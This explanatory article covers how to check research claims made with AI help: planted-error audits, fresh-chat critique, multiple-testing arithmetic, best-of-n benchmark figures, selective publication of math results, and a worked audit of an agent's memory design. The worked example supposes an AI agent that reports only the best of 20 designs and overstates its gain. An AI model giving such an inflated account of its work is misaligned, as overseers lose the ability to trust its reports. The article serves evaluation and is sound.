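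AI systems can still be very useful for finding mistakes that people can then confirm. Queen and colleagues planted errors in research projects and asked people to find them. Some people had only the paper and code, while others could question an AI auditor with access to the full project records. The share of reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the group with the auditor. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, but the experiment suggests that an AI's specific objections are more useful than its general approval.

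*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, is written for people who have spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot and have come to believe it is a breakthrough. It advises them to ask a different model for a critical assessment in a new conversation, without the earlier chat or any saved memory, and to look for a prediction that could prove the idea wrong.

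A new conversation helps because the model no longer has weeks of enthusiastic messages to build on. But it may still miss the same error, so its approval isn't enough to show that the system works, and asking ten models until one approves would be worse than asking once.

The best next step depends on the idea. Someone with a new algorithm can compare it with a standard one on data that neither the person nor the chatbot used to develop it. Someone with a proof can ask a mathematician who knows Lean to read the formal statement, then run Lean's kernel to check the proof. A theory of physics should first reproduce some well-measured quantity without being adjusted to fit it. People who cannot explain their idea in their own words are probably not ready to ask an expert to spend time on it.

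### Counting the attempts

Even a fair test sometimes passes a method that doesn't work. Suppose this happens 5% of the time, and an agent tests 20 useless methods. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent will have at least one apparent success to report 64% of the time. A reader who sees only that result will think the chance of a false success was 5%.

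A second test with fresh data largely solves the problem. A useless method would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the chance that any of the 20 passes both is about 5%. The second test must be independent of the first. If the agent uses the second test's results to adjust the methods and tries again, the risk rises again.

The number of attempts also affects how capable a system seems. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions in which an older model, OpenAI's o1-preview, performed well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of competitions. Both figures are accurate, but achieving the second in practice would require running the system eight times and having someone pick out the best attempt.

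If every attempt had the same independent 16.9% chance of success, at least one attempt in a set of eight would have succeeded 77% of the time. The actual figure was much lower, probably because the model could often win a medal in some competitions and almost never in others. More attempts help most when success is partly a matter of luck, and they do little when a task is beyond the system's ability.

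People benefit from selection as well. In another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe, the human result for 32 hours of work was the best of four eight-hour attempts. OpenAI discloses in *first proof submissions* that, for some of its answers to a set of research-level mathematics problems, people selected the best of a few attempts.

Selective publication can give a misleading impression of how often a system succeeds, even when every published result has a valid formal proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. That rate is remarkable for research problems, but much lower than a list of successes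 suggests. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show mathematicians where the model is weak.

### A full check of the memory design

The memory design from the opening section is a simple example of how to combine these checks. All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent reports that its design reduced wrong answers by 30%, from 20% to 14%.

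An evaluator would start by separating the claims and deciding what would refute each one.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The design works as described. | The program never stores or retrieves the earlier text. |
| It reduces errors. | A hidden test shows no improvement. |
| It is better than existing designs. | A well-tuned existing design does as well with the same computing budget. |
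| The memory causes the improvement. | The improvement remains after someone removes the memory. |

Next, the evaluator writes down a prediction before seeing any new results. For example, the new design's error rate, averaged over five runs, should be at least 2 percentage points lower than that of the best existing design. The advantage should be largest for questions about the beginning of a long text and disappear for texts short enough to need no memory. An improvement on short texts would suggest that something other than the memory was responsible.

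A fair comparison gives the existing design as much computing power and tuning time as the new one. Suppose this reduces the existing design's error rate from 20% to 18%. A third of the reported improvement would disappear, even though every number in the agent's report was accurate.

The evaluator then writes 4,000 new questions and keeps them where the agent cannot reach them. With only 100 questions, a six-point difference could easily be chance, because the typical random error in the difference would be about five points. With 4,000, it is less than one point. The evaluator also runs each design five times with new random seeds, in case the original result was lucky.

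| | Existing design | New design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| With equal computing budgets | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Hidden test, average of five runs | 18.2% | 15.8% | 2.4 points |

The prediction was correct, but errors fell by 13%, not the 30% the agent reported. If the new design was better in all five runs, luck with the seeds is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the two designs were equally good.

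To find out what caused the improvement, the evaluator removes the memory and leaves everything else unchanged. If the error rate rises from 15.8% to 17.4%, the memory accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.4-point improvement. The remaining 0.8 might come from clearer instructions that the agent wrote while building the memory. Those instructions could be useful too, but they are not evidence that the memory works.

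The evaluator also asks how many designs the agent tried. Suppose the evaluator finds 20 in the logs, and the agent reported the one that scored best on its own test. Choosing the best of 20 would help explain why the agent's result was too optimistic. It does not undermine the hidden test, because only the chosen design was tested on it. If the agent had chosen the design by comparing all 20 on the hidden test, the evaluator would need a new set of questions.

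The logs should also record human help. If an engineer fixed the code that retrieves stored text, the design may work well, but its success is weaker evidence that the agent could have built it alone.

Finally, someone outside the project builds the memory from the written description, without the agent's code, and tests it with another language model and different texts. If errors again fall by about two points, the idea probably works beyond the original project. If they don't, the outsider can try the agent's code on the same texts. An improvement would then suggest that the description left out something important, while no improvement would suggest that the design works only under the original conditions.
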